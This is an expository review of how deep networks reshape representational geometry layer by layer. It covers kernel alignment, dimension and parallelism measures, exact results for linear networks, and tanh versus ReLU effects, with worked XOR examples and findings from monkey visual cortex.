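# How Deep Networks Untangle Task-Relevant Structure Layer by Layer

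## How the geometry of a layer is measured

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing it through a chain of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the activities in the layer below, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In symbols, h = φ(Wg + b), where g and h are the lists of activities in the layer below and in this layer, W and b hold the weights and constants, and φ is the activation function. Two common choices for φ are tanh, which levels off at both ends, and ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which gives zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the targets, which are the correct answers for the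 training examples.

The readout of a deep network is usually linear, meaning that it only takes weighted sums of the final hidden layer's activities, so any nonlinear computation has to happen in the hidden layers. A layer's representation of an input is the list of activities it produces for that input. In a trained network, early layers tend to arrange examples much as the raw input does, and late layers arrange them more as the targets do. We need numbers that describe these arrangements to measure how quickly they change from layer to layer and how the change depends on the task and the activation function.

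### Clouds of points and untangled classes

If a layer has 100 units, each example is a point in a space with 100 axes, one per unit, and a dataset is a cloud of these points. The images of cats form one smaller cloud and the images of dogs another. Neuroscientists represent the activity of brain cells in the same way, with firing rates as the coordinates. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews the uses of this approach for both brains and artificial networks.

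A readout that compares a weighted sum with a threshold divides this space along a flat surface called a hyperplane. It can tell cats from dogs without error only if some hyperplane has the whole cat cloud on one side and the whole dog cloud on the other. Two classes are linearly separable if such a hyperplane exists.

The smallest standard example of classes that a linear readout cannot separate is the exclusive-or problem (XOR), which has four points. Each input (x₁, x₂) has coordinates of +1 or −1, and its label is the product x₁x₂, which is +1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ. The inputs are the corners of a square, and each class occupies two opposite corners. A linear readout would need w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b to be positive at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two inequalities gives b > 0. It would also need the same expression to be negative at the other two corners,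 which gives b < 0, so no choice of weights and bias works.

Two ReLU units solve this problem, one computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the other ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). They move the corner (1, 1) to (2, 0), the corner (−1, −1) to (0, 2), and both corners of the other class to (0, 0). The line where the two activities sum to 1 then separates the classes. This is a small example of untangling, in which a layer changes the representation so that a linear readout can separate classes it could not separate before.

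The term "untangling" comes from research on vision in the brain. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked why recognising objects is hard when primates do it in a fraction of a second. They treated each image on the retina as a point in a space of about a million dimensions, one for each ganglion cell that carries signals out of the eye. As a face turns, shifts or changes size, its point moves over a curved surface, called the object's manifold. On their account, the surfaces of two faces are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so the retina's activity contains the information about which face is present. Recognition is hard mostly because that information is in a format where no flat cut puts one sheet on each side.

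DiCarlo and Cox proposed that the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), flattens and separates these surfaces step by step. Their main evidence was an earlier experiment in which linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the activity of about 200 IT neurons despite changes in the object's position and size. More powerful classifiers did little better on the same neurons, and linear classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. This comparison between recorded IT neurons and simulated V1 neurons supported a large change somewhere between the two areas, but it didn't show how much each area along the stream contributes.

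They also distinguished two ways to untangle the surfaces. In the textbook picture, every IT neuron responds only to an object's identity, so each surface shrinks to a point. Real IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in position and size, but a population of them can still flatten the surfaces and line them up. Pose and position can then be read out along with identity.

### Comparing layers through pairs of examples

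Layers differ in width and their units are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 5 of one layer doesn't correspond to unit 5 of another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead compares tables of similarities between examples. The method first subtracts each unit's mean over the dataset from its activities. Then, for every pair of examples, it multiplies their activities unit by unit and adds up the products. The resulting table of inner products is the kernel matrix. An entry is positive when two examples push the units away from their averages in similar directions, and negative when they push in opposite ones. For n examples the table is n by n, however many units the layer has, and so are the tables for the raw inputs and the targets. Without the subtraction, the shared mean of ReLU activities, which are never negative, would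 make any two ReLU layers look alike.

Kernel alignment measures how well two such tables agree:

C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁²) Tr(K₂²))

Here Tr(K₁K₂), the trace of the matrix product, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables. Much of the literature calls the score centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If each table is written as a single list of n² numbers, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two lists. *SOTAlign* (2026) proves this fact, which is used repeatedly below. The cosine cannot be negative because, as Kornblith and colleagues show, its numerator equals the sum of the squared inner products between every feature of one representation and every feature of the other. The score therefore runs from 0, when no unit of one representation correlates with any unit of the other, to 1, when the tables are proportional.

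Three uses of the formula recur in work on depth. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) defines target alignment as the alignment of a layer's representation with the target outputs, and input alignment as its alignment with the raw inputs. Input-output alignment compares the inputs with the targets directly, so it depends only on the task.

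XOR is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a layer represents each input as (x₁, x₂, a·x₁x₂), which keeps the square of inputs and adds the label, scaled by a, as a third coordinate. In the input kernel, each corner of the square has inner product 2 with itself, −2 with the opposite corner and 0 with its two neighbours. In the target kernel, the entry is +1 for corners with the same label and −1 for corners with different labels. Multiplying the two kernels entry by entry and summing each row gives 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the input-output alignment of XOR is zero.

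The layer's kernel is the input kernel plus a² times the target kernel. Summed squares come to 32 for the input kernel, 16 for the target kernel and, since the two do not overlap, 32 + 16a⁴ for the layer's. The layer's overlap with the targets is 16a² and its overlap with the inputs is 32. Dividing out gives

- target alignment = a² / √(2 + a⁴)
- input alignment = √2 / √(2 + a⁴)

With a = 0, the layer copies the input, and the values are 0 and 1. With a = 1 they are 0.58 and 0.82, and with a = 2 they are 0.94 and 0.33.

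### Why the two alignments are not independent

Square the two expressions and add them, and the sum is exactly 1 for every a. Part of this is peculiar to the example, but an inequality holds for every task whose input-output alignment is zero. Scale the three kernels, written as lists, to length 1. Zero input-output alignment means that the input list and the target list are perpendicular. The layer's list then splits into a part along the input list, a part along the target list and a remainder perpendicular to both. The lengths of the first two parts are the input alignment and the target alignment, since each is a cosine. By Pythagoras,

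(input alignment)² + (target alignment)² + (length of remainder)² = 1

and the first two terms can add up to at most 1.

A target alignment of 0.9 therefore limits input alignment to at most 0.44 in any network, however it was trained. If an experiment on such a task shows target alignment rising with depth and input alignment falling, a large rise already forces much of the fall, so the two curves should not count as separate findings. The early layers are more informative, because a target alignment of 0.3 still allows any input alignment up to 0.95.

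The remainder is also informative. For the two ReLU units above, target alignment is 0.45 and input alignment is 0.63, and their squares sum to 0.6. Those units respond to x₁ + x₂ and to the label but not to x₁ − x₂. The layer has therefore discarded half of the input's variation, and its kernel matches neither the input kernel nor a mixture of the input and target kernels.

The cap is looser for tasks with positive input-output alignment. Angles between lists obey the triangle inequality, so the angle from input to layer plus the angle from layer to target must be at least the angle from input to target. If the input-output alignment is 0.3, a layer with a target alignment of 0.9 can have an input alignment of up to 0.69.

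### Dimension, parallelism and transfer

Alignment compares a cloud with a reference. Other measures describe the cloud itself, and the simplest of them counts dimensions. The eigenvalues λ of the kernel matrix are proportional to the variance of the cloud along its principal axes, and the participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) notes that the participation ratio ranges from 1, when one axis has all the variance, to the rank of the matrix, when all the axes in use have equal shares. It measures linear dimension, so a curve that winds through many axes scores high even though its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to move along it, is one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) finds that subtracting each unit's mean over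 examples gives a different dimension from subtracting each example's mean over units. It recommends subtracting each unit's mean for questions about how a network encodes a set of stimuli.

In the XOR layer the eigenvalues are 4, 4 and 4a², so the participation ratio is (2 + a²)²/(2 + a⁴). It rises from 2 at a = 0 to 3 at a = 1, where the four points form a regular tetrahedron, and falls again as a grows further and the label axis accounts for most of the variance. Dimension also limits target alignment. If a cloud has equal variance along D axes and one of them carries a two-way label, its target alignment is 1/√D. A layer with 100 such axes therefore has a target alignment of 0.1, even when the label is perfectly readable.

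Two further measures come from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020), a study of neurons recorded in monkeys as the animals switched between two sets of rules, with no cue showing which set applied. Both measures test whether a neural population encodes a variable, such as which set of rules applies, in the same way under different conditions. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to report the variable under some conditions and tested under others, averaged over the possible choices of training and test conditions. The parallelism score compares the vectors that run from the mean representation for one value of the variable to the mean for the other, with one vector for each setting of the other variables. The score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors.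 Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score over the possible ways of pairing conditions, while Alleman and colleagues average over the settings of the other variables.

For x₁ in the XOR layer, the arrow is (2, 0, 2a) when x₂ = +1 and (2, 0, −2a) when x₂ = −1, so the cosine between the two arrows is (1 − a²)/(1 + a²). *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) calls this score abstraction and derives the same expression for any two binary variables whose kernel has the necessary symmetry, with a² replaced by the ratio of the XOR eigenvalue to the variable's own eigenvalue. The XOR component acts as noise for x₁. For the label x₁x₂, the XOR component is the signal and the x₁ component is the noise, so the cosine changes sign.

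| a | Target alignment | Participation ratio | Parallelism of the label | Parallelism of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

CCGP follows the same pattern. A classifier that learns x₁ from the two points with x₂ = +1 weights the coordinates in the proportion (1, 0, a). On the other two points, its score has the sign of x₁(1 − a²), so it classifies both correctly when a is below 1, gives both a score of zero when a is 1, and misclassifies both when a is above 1. But x₁ is still linearly decodable at every a, because a classifier trained on all four points can use the first coordinate, which equals x₁.

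Real points are noisy, and Yang and colleagues approximate the resulting error rate as Φ(−dα/2σ). Here α is the parallelism score, d is the distance between the two class means under the test condition, σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the classifier's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, raising a from 0 to 0.5 moves the class means further apart, but α drops to 0.6 and the error grows from about 2% to 9%.

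The gap between decoding and transfer also appears in neural recordings. After a picture came on, Bernardi and colleagues could decode the current rule set from the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. They also trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits from 1 to 8, with one output for odd or even and another for large or small. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a linear classifier could learn nearly all of these splits almost perfectly from the last hidden layer. Only the two splits that the network had trained on had a CCGP above chance.

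### What alignment leaves out

Kernel alignment does not depend on which units carry a feature, because rotating the cloud or renumbering the units leaves every inner product unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property, since two training runs that start from different random weights need not put a feature in the same unit. But it also means that alignment can miss differences in how units are organised. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small image networks on handwritten digits, some with an extra training term that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed near 98.5%. Ordinary networks aligned as closely with the specialised networks as with each other (0.976 in both cases), while a measure of how the units group by their response profiles dropped from 0.96 to 0.50.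 The specialised networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred images, with a mean accuracy of 28% against 32%, so the difference in organisation that alignment missed did affect behaviour.

A variable can also be linearly decodable while alignment is low. When a = 0.1 in the XOR layer, target alignment is 0.007, but a readout that multiplies the third coordinate by ten still gets every label right. Alignment is low because, as Kornblith and colleagues' formula shows, it weights each principal axis by its variance, and the label lies along a low-variance axis. Harvey and colleagues explain the same effect through linear readouts. Suppose we fit one readout to each of two representations, using the same random target value for each example and a penalty on large weights. Kernel alignment is the normalised agreement between the two readouts' outputs, averaged over many draws of the targets.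 A feature that needs a weight of ten contributes little under that penalty. Discounting such a feature is defensible when noise is present, because the large weight also amplifies noise tenfold, but it makes low target alignment weak evidence that a layer lacks the label.

The score can also change when the available information stays the same. Four units that each carry x₁x₂ at strength 1 have the same kernel as one unit at strength 2, so adding three copies of a unit raises target alignment from 0.58 to 0.94. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplication among the changes that affect the raw score, along with unequal scaling and redundant features. Noise can lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce their alignment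 towards zero when there are many examples. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), the value that alignment approaches in large samples can depend on whether the numbers of examples and units grow together or one after the other, so comparing layers of very different widths requires care.

Another problem is that alignment can underrate useful representations. With class labels as targets, it reaches exactly 1 only if every example of a class has the same representation, as in the textbook picture of IT. The flattened surfaces that DiCarlo and Cox preferred score lower, though they may serve a linear readout equally well and also retain pose. Studies of image classifiers therefore often add direct measures of the classes, such as separation fuzziness, which compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, or manifold capacity, which measures how many class clouds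 a linear readout can split under random labels. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) made the input classes of a two-layer network easier or harder to separate by varying the dimension of each class cloud. Before training, manifold capacity correctly ranked the resulting representations by usefulness, but target alignment ranked them in the wrong order.

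### Rich and lazy learning

These quantities describe a layer at one moment, but they don't show whether training produced its geometry. A network can learn its task while its hidden layers hardly change, an observation that Chou and colleagues trace to work by Chizat and colleagues in 2019. If a network's output is multiplied by a large constant, tiny adjustments to the weights are enough to fit the targets, and the hidden representations stay almost as they were at random initialisation. This is called lazy learning. With a small constant, the weights have to move further and the hidden representations change substantially, which is called rich learning. Intermediate constants give intermediate cases, so an experimenter can vary the constant and measure how the geometry changes. When Chou and colleagues did this with an 11-layer image classifier, test accuracy rose during training at both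 the lazy and rich extremes, but the classes became more untangled the richer the training was.

A lazy network still has a geometry that varies with depth, because random weights followed by a nonlinear function also rearrange points. A trained network's curve of target alignment therefore needs to be compared with the curve from the same network before training. The starting point can differ a good deal between networks. In recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, Chou and colleagues varied the rank of the initial connection weights, which is the number of independent patterns in them. Manifold capacity ended at about the same value in every case, but it started lower in the low-rank networks, so measuring only the change would have made them appear to have learned more than the others.

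## Linear networks: an exact account of each layer

A linear network has no activation function, so each unit only takes a weighted sum of the activities in the layer below. With L hidden layers, the network computes

ŷ = W_r W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ x

where x is the input, W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of the hidden layers and W_r is the readout. The product of these matrices is itself a single matrix, so the network computes nothing that a linear readout of the raw input could not.

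The hidden layers are still worth studying because many sets of weights have the same product. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can copy its input using any two weights with w₁w₂ = 1, so the hidden activity could be a hundred times the input or a hundredth of it. With more units, the early matrices can stretch some directions of the data and shrink others, and the later ones can undo the distortion. The solution the network reaches depends on the data, the starting weights and the training method.

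Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, use linear networks for this reason, and add that the training error is a non-convex function of the weights, as it is in nonlinear networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, recount a 2014 result by Saxe and colleagues that a deep linear network with suitable starting weights learns the components of the input-output relation one after another, strongest first.

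### Splitting the data into modes

Yang and colleagues solve a small case in which the parallelism score can vary. Every example has a shape, square or circle, and a colour, red or blue. Coding these as s = ±1 and c = ±1 gives four classes, all of the same size. Any vector that depends only on s and c has the form

v₀ + s·v_S + c·v_C + sc·v_SC

Here v_S is what shape contributes regardless of colour, and v_C is what colour contributes regardless of shape. The last term is the interaction (the XOR component from the previous section), which makes the shape direction differ between red and blue examples.

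If the four vectors are perpendicular, the kernel matrix splits into independent parts called modes. There is one mode each for shape, colour, the interaction and the overall mean, and a fifth for the variation of examples around their class means. The eigenvalue λ of a mode measures its strength, and the earlier formula for the parallelism score becomes, for shape,

α = (λ_S − λ_SC) / (λ_S + λ_SC)

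An exact solution requires that swapping the names "red" and "blue", or "square" and "circle", leave the kernels' inner products unchanged, and that examples within a class be interchangeable. The input, target and hidden kernels then share the same modes. A wide layer with random weights nearly preserves inner products, so if the inputs have this symmetry, the untrained network approximately has it too.

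Yang and colleagues also assume that the readout is always optimal for the current hidden layer, given a penalty on large readout weights. This describes a readout that learns much faster than the layers below it. They compared training under this assumption with ordinary gradient descent in a network with four hidden units, using 12 random seeds and 800 training steps. The two methods differed in error and parallelism early in training, because an ordinary readout that starts at zero first has to learn a useful map. The differences became small later, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the assumption describes the earliest phase.

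With one hidden layer, each mode then follows its own equation:

dλ/dt = 2γ · λ · x · y / (1 + γλ)²

Here x and y are the strengths of the mode in the inputs and the targets, and γ is large when the readout penalty is small. A weak mode grows exponentially at a rate set by the product xy, and its growth slows once γλ passes 1. If the targets do not contain a mode, y is zero and the mode keeps its initial strength throughout training.

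### The layer rule

In a deeper network, suppose that each hidden layer passes on every mode without mixing it with the others. Layer j multiplies the amplitude of a mode by some gain g_j, and so multiplies its eigenvalue by g_j². Yang and colleagues assume that a mode has the same squared gain, u², in every hidden layer, although different modes can have different gains. Starting from the input eigenvalue λ(0), the eigenvalue at layer ℓ is then

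λ(ℓ) = λ(0) · u^(2ℓ)

Their gradient equations give some support for equal gains. For a given mode, g_j² grows at the same rate in every layer, so the difference in g_j² between any two layers stays at its starting value. Small initial differences therefore matter less as the gains grow. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, also arrive at a constant factor per layer, but derive it from a Bayesian theory of symmetric data instead of assuming it.

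The rule determines how parallelism changes with depth. Each layer multiplies λ_S by one constant and λ_SC by another, so the ratio λ_S/λ_SC also changes by a constant factor per layer and its logarithm changes in equal steps. The parallelism score depends on the same ratio, through

arctanh α = ½ log(λ_S/λ_SC)

where arctanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. At any moment in training, therefore,

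arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) · arctanh α(input) + (ℓ/L) · arctanh α(L)

On the arctanh scale, the hidden layers are equally spaced between the raw inputs and the last hidden layer.

### Where training ends, and when depth helps

After long training, the last hidden layer settles at a fraction L/(L+1) of the way from the inputs to the targets:

arctanh α(L) → [arctanh α(input) + L · arctanh α(target)] / (L + 1)

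L + 1 is the number of weight matrices, including the readout. Together they must turn the shape-to-interaction ratio of the inputs into that of the targets, and at the end of training each contributes an equal factor. The readout contributes the last factor, so the ratio in the last hidden layer has not yet reached that of the targets.

With four hidden layers, an input score of 0.1 and a target score of 0.9, the ratio λ_S/λ_SC rises from 1.22 in the inputs to 19 in the targets, so each of the five matrices multiplies it by 1.73.

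| Layer | λ_S/λ_SC | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1.22 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3.66 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 6.34 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 10.98 | 0.83 |
| Targets | 19.00 | 0.90 |

The parallelism score rises by 0.26 in the first layer and by about 0.11 in the fourth, although both layers have the same effect on the modes. The score cannot exceed 1, and the same change in the ratio changes it less when it is already high. A parallelism curve that flattens with depth is therefore not evidence that late layers do less.

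The endpoint law also determines when depth helps. With these scores, the last layer scores 0.66 in a network with one hidden layer, 0.83 with four and 0.89 with forty. Adding layers brings the last layer closer to the targets, which raises its score only if the targets have a higher parallelism score than the inputs. If the inputs score 0.9 and the targets 0.1, the last layer still scores 0.66 with one hidden layer, but only 0.36 with four.

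Ordinary classification labels, with one output for shape and another for colour, contain no interaction, so the target score and the limit for every hidden layer are both 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that the interaction matters more when a network learns to predict the next word, because each target is a sample from a distribution.

The hidden eigenvalues in this theory never stop growing. The loss penalizes only the readout weights, so the network can always reduce it a little by enlarging the hidden activities and shrinking the readout. The ratios between modes do converge, but slowly, because λ grows only as t^(L/(L+1)). They would reach the same values if all L + 1 matrices had the same slight penalty, because dividing each mode's total gain equally among the matrices minimizes the penalty for that gain.

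### Initialisation scale and overshoot

The size of the starting weights affects the path to the endpoint but not the endpoint itself. In the example with one hidden layer, the product xy for the interaction is only 4% of the product for shape. While both modes are weak, shape grows many times over and the interaction hardly changes, so the parallelism score rises towards 1. Shape's growth then slows as its eigenvalue becomes large, the interaction catches up, and the score falls back to 0.66.

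Yang and colleagues prove that this overshoot occurs whenever the input and target scores add up to a positive number and the network starts below its endpoint. The peak is higher when the starting weights are smaller. Solving their equations for the example gives a peak of 0.99 when γλ_S starts at 0.01 and 0.74 when it starts at 1. Both figures assume that the hidden layer starts with the same λ_S/λ_SC as the inputs. The overshoot vanishes in the lazy limit, where the starting weights are very large.

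The time the network spends near a perfect score grows as the logarithm of one over the starting scale of the weights, so an experimenter who trains from tiny weights for a fixed number of steps could easily mistake the plateau for the final state. The size of the overshoot in ordinary training is less certain, because the overshoot happens early, when the assumption of an optimal readout is least accurate. But Yang and colleagues saw the score of a small convolutional network rise and then fall during training, so the effect is not confined to their equations.

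### From modes to alignment

When two kernels share their modes and each mode is a single direction, kernel alignment is the cosine between their lists of eigenvalues. This rule gives both target alignment and input alignment. For example, if the inputs have two modes of equal strength and only one appears in the target, the input list is (1, 1) and the target list is (1, 0), so the input-output alignment is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

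Now let training give the target mode a relative gain of u² = 3, so that each layer multiplies its eigenvalue by three times as much as the other's. Up to an overall scale, the list at layer ℓ is (3^ℓ, 1), and therefore

- target alignment = 3^ℓ / √(9^ℓ + 1)
- input alignment = (3^ℓ + 1) / √(2(9^ℓ + 1))

The table also shows a harder version of the task, in which the inputs have nine irrelevant modes instead of one.

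| Layer | Target alignment, one irrelevant mode | Input alignment, one irrelevant mode | Target alignment, nine irrelevant modes | Input alignment, nine irrelevant modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.71 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.32 |

As the target mode comes to dominate, the layer's kernel becomes proportional to the target kernel, so input alignment falls towards a lower limit equal to the input-output alignment. In these examples, input alignment is also as high as the triangle inequality allows for the layer's target alignment, because the layer's list of eigenvalues always lies in the plane of the input and target lists, somewhere between them. With one irrelevant mode, the input and target lists are 45° apart, and by layer 1 the layer's list is 27° from the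 input list and 18° from the target list, which add up to exactly 45°.

Adding irrelevant modes delays the rise in target alignment without changing its form. With nine irrelevant modes, the column of target alignments is the easy column moved down by one layer. A task with more irrelevant modes therefore needs more layers to reach a given target alignment if the gain per layer is the same. But that gain depends on the task, the depth and the length of training. If a network amplifies the target mode 27-fold in total, its gain per layer is 3 with three hidden layers but only 1.73 with six.

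### A Bayesian calculation and a single training step

The layer rule describes gradient descent under special conditions, so it is useful to compare it with results from other approaches. van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, do not follow training over time. They consider all the weights that fit the training data, with small weights more probable than large ones, and average the kernels over them. Their networks are very wide, the number of examples P grows in proportion to the width, and they scale the output so that learning is rich. The average kernel at layer ℓ is

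K_ℓ = K₀ + P^(−(1−ℓ/L)) · Y U^(−(L−ℓ+1)) Yᵀ

K₀ is the input kernel, Y holds the targets and U is a small matrix with one row per output. Every layer keeps the input kernel and adds a term built from the targets. With 10,000 examples and four hidden layers, the target term is multiplied by 0.001 in the first hidden layer, 0.01 in the second, 0.1 in the third and 1 in the fourth. In lazy networks, the learned part is small in every layer, scaling as one over the width.

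These factors seem to barely change the early layers. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled networks with two hidden layers trained on 200 examples, and the class structure was hardly visible in the first layer's activity but obvious in the second's. Kernel alignment, however, sums a weak pattern over all P² entries of the table.

Suppose the inputs are perpendicular with unit length, and half the labels are +1 and half are −1. Then U is 1, the target mode has eigenvalue 1 + P^(ℓ/L), and every other mode has eigenvalue 1. For 10,000 examples and four layers, the target mode's eigenvalues are 11, 101, 1,001 and 10,001, so each layer multiplies the eigenvalue by roughly ten. Target alignment rises from 0.01 in the inputs to 0.11, 0.71, 0.995 and almost exactly 1 in the four layers. With 200 examples and two hidden layers, alignment is about 0.73 in the first layer. On this kind of data, the Bayesian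 formula therefore agrees closely with the constant-gain rule, although the formula adds a term to the eigenvalue and the rule multiplies it.

A network's hidden layers can develop strong geometry without changing what the network computes. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky show that the average prediction of their rich linear network is identical to that of a lazy one. On the first three classes of handwritten digits, the rich networks had a lower test error, but only because individual networks varied less around the average. A rise in target alignment is therefore weak evidence that the network has found a better input-output function.

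Bhandarkar and Hanin examine the start of learning, after a single step of gradient descent from random weights. In an infinitely wide network with n examples and one output, the kernel of layer ℓ changes from K to

K + (η²d_ℓ/n²) · K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6

where η is the step size and y is the list of targets. The added term is a single pattern that points towards the targets as far as the input kernel allows. Its coefficient d_ℓ is the sum 1² + 2² + … + ℓ², which is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers. It grows with depth because the activity of a layer reflects the updates to all the weight matrices below it. Simulations of a ten-layer network approached these coefficients as its width increased.

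Deeper layers therefore change more from the first step, but the change grows roughly cubically in ℓ, not geometrically. Random matrices do not yet pass on each mode with a matching gain, so the equal-gain rule can only describe a later stage of training. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) reports a related pattern in deep linear networks that learn one layer at a time, where inputs with the same label acquire a common component and become more alike from layer to layer.

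The first step also changes the predictions little. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a new readout to the updated features with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). Its predictions equal those of the same readout fitted to the original features, multiplied by a constant that is at least 1, and exactly 1 when there is no penalty. This rescaling can partly correct the penalty's shrinkage, but it also amplifies noise. They prove that it gives no advantage over ridge regression on the original features with a well-tuned penalty when the inputs vary equally in all directions, or when the inputs' one strong direction is unrelated to the target. It can help when that direction is strong enough and aligned closely enough with the target.

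### Tests on image networks and monkey visual cortex

Yang and colleagues tested their predictions on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of coloured objects. They used images of red and blue cubes and spheres in which the object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and wall varied freely. The networks were small ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Their ReLU units and convolutions violate several of the theory's assumptions.

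To test the effect of depth, they added an interaction to the targets, which lowered the target score to 0.6, and trained 20 networks at each of four depths, from two blocks to eight. The final parallelism score of the last block increased with depth, and within the eight-block networks the score increased from early blocks to late ones. In a separate experiment with two-block networks, they tried starting weights with variances from 0.03 to 30, and the highest score reached during training decreased as the variance grew.

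All three results are in the predicted direction. The initialisation result is the most informative, because almost any account in which late layers resemble the targets would also predict the increase from block to block. None of the experiments tests whether the steps are equal on the arctanh scale.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the increase in the ventral visual stream, using public recordings from areas V4 and IT of two macaques. Pictures of fruits, animals, boats and tables gave two binary concepts, whether the object is natural (fruits and animals) and whether it has limbs (animals and tables). The recordings cover 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, so they repeatedly drew 88 IT sites at random to keep the comparison fair. The parallelism score was higher in IT by 0.68 for both concepts, with 95% intervals that excluded zero.

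Linear classifiers showed the same ordering in their cross-condition accuracy (CCGP).

| Concept | Transfer accuracy in V4 | Transfer accuracy in IT |
|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 0.371 | 0.599 |
| Natural | 0.389 | 0.655 |

Chance is 0.5, so the classifiers did worse than guessing in V4. A direction that separated tables from boats tended to point the wrong way for animals and fruits, which implies a negative parallelism score. The layer rule allows this, since the score changes sign when a concept's own mode overtakes the interaction. But the transfer in IT is modest, and one of the recorded animals contributed only 18 of the V4 sites. Two areas can also show an increase but not whether it happens in equal steps, which would take recordings from at least three stages to test.

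### What a linear network cannot do

A linear layer cannot untangle classes. If a hidden layer computes h = Ax, then a readout w·h equals (Aᵀw)·x, which is a readout of the raw input. Any hyperplane that separates two classes in the hidden layer therefore corresponds to one that already separates them in the input. In the examples above, a linear readout of the raw input could already recover the label. The layers only increased the label's share of the variance, which raises target alignment and can help a classifier transfer between conditions.

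The layer rule shows the same limit for XOR. The target is the interaction mode, which the four corners of the square do not contain, so λ(0) = 0. Multiplying by u^(2ℓ) leaves this value at zero at every depth, whatever the gain, so target alignment also stays at zero. Only an activation function can create the missing mode. Yang and colleagues find that the choice of function changes the geometry the network learns, as do van Meegen and Sompolinsky.

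## One hidden layer: why tanh and ReLU learn different geometry

The activation function affects how far training replaces the geometry of the inputs with that of the targets. Alleman and colleagues isolated this effect by comparing tanh and ReLU networks with one hidden layer on tasks where both performed well.

### Four clusters and two classes

For the basic task, Alleman and colleagues drew four cluster centres, x₁ to x₄, at random from a normal distribution and generated inputs by adding normal noise with a variance of 1 to a centre. Clusters 1 and 2 made up one class and clusters 3 and 4 the other. Random centres in a high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the input-output alignment of the centres alone is about 1/√3, or 0.58. The readout weights stayed fixed at +1 or −1, and training changed only the hidden layer. The results come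 from 20 networks of each kind.

Tanh networks took on the geometry of the targets, with high target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition accuracy (CCGP), while ReLU networks had higher input alignment. A linear classifier could read the trained labels from either hidden layer with high accuracy, which increased during training. It could also decode labelings the networks had not trained on, such as clusters 1 and 3 against clusters 2 and 4. Its accuracy on these was high for both kinds of network, but during training it rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks. Networks with trainable readouts behaved in essentially the same way as those with fixed readouts.

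### How the slope of the activation function steers a unit

The explanation starts from the gradient step for the incoming weights w of one hidden unit:

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

The sum runs over examples. εᵢ is the network's error on example i multiplied by the unit's readout weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. If the unit's readout weight favours the class containing clusters 1 and 2, ε is positive on those clusters and negative on clusters 3 and 4. Alleman and colleagues assume that the errors have the same size on all four clusters, which is reasonable because the clusters have equivalent roles in the task.

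In a linear network the slope is always 1, and the step points along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the between-class direction. The within-class directions are x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. Training can make a unit more selective within a class only if the slope differs between two clusters with the same label.

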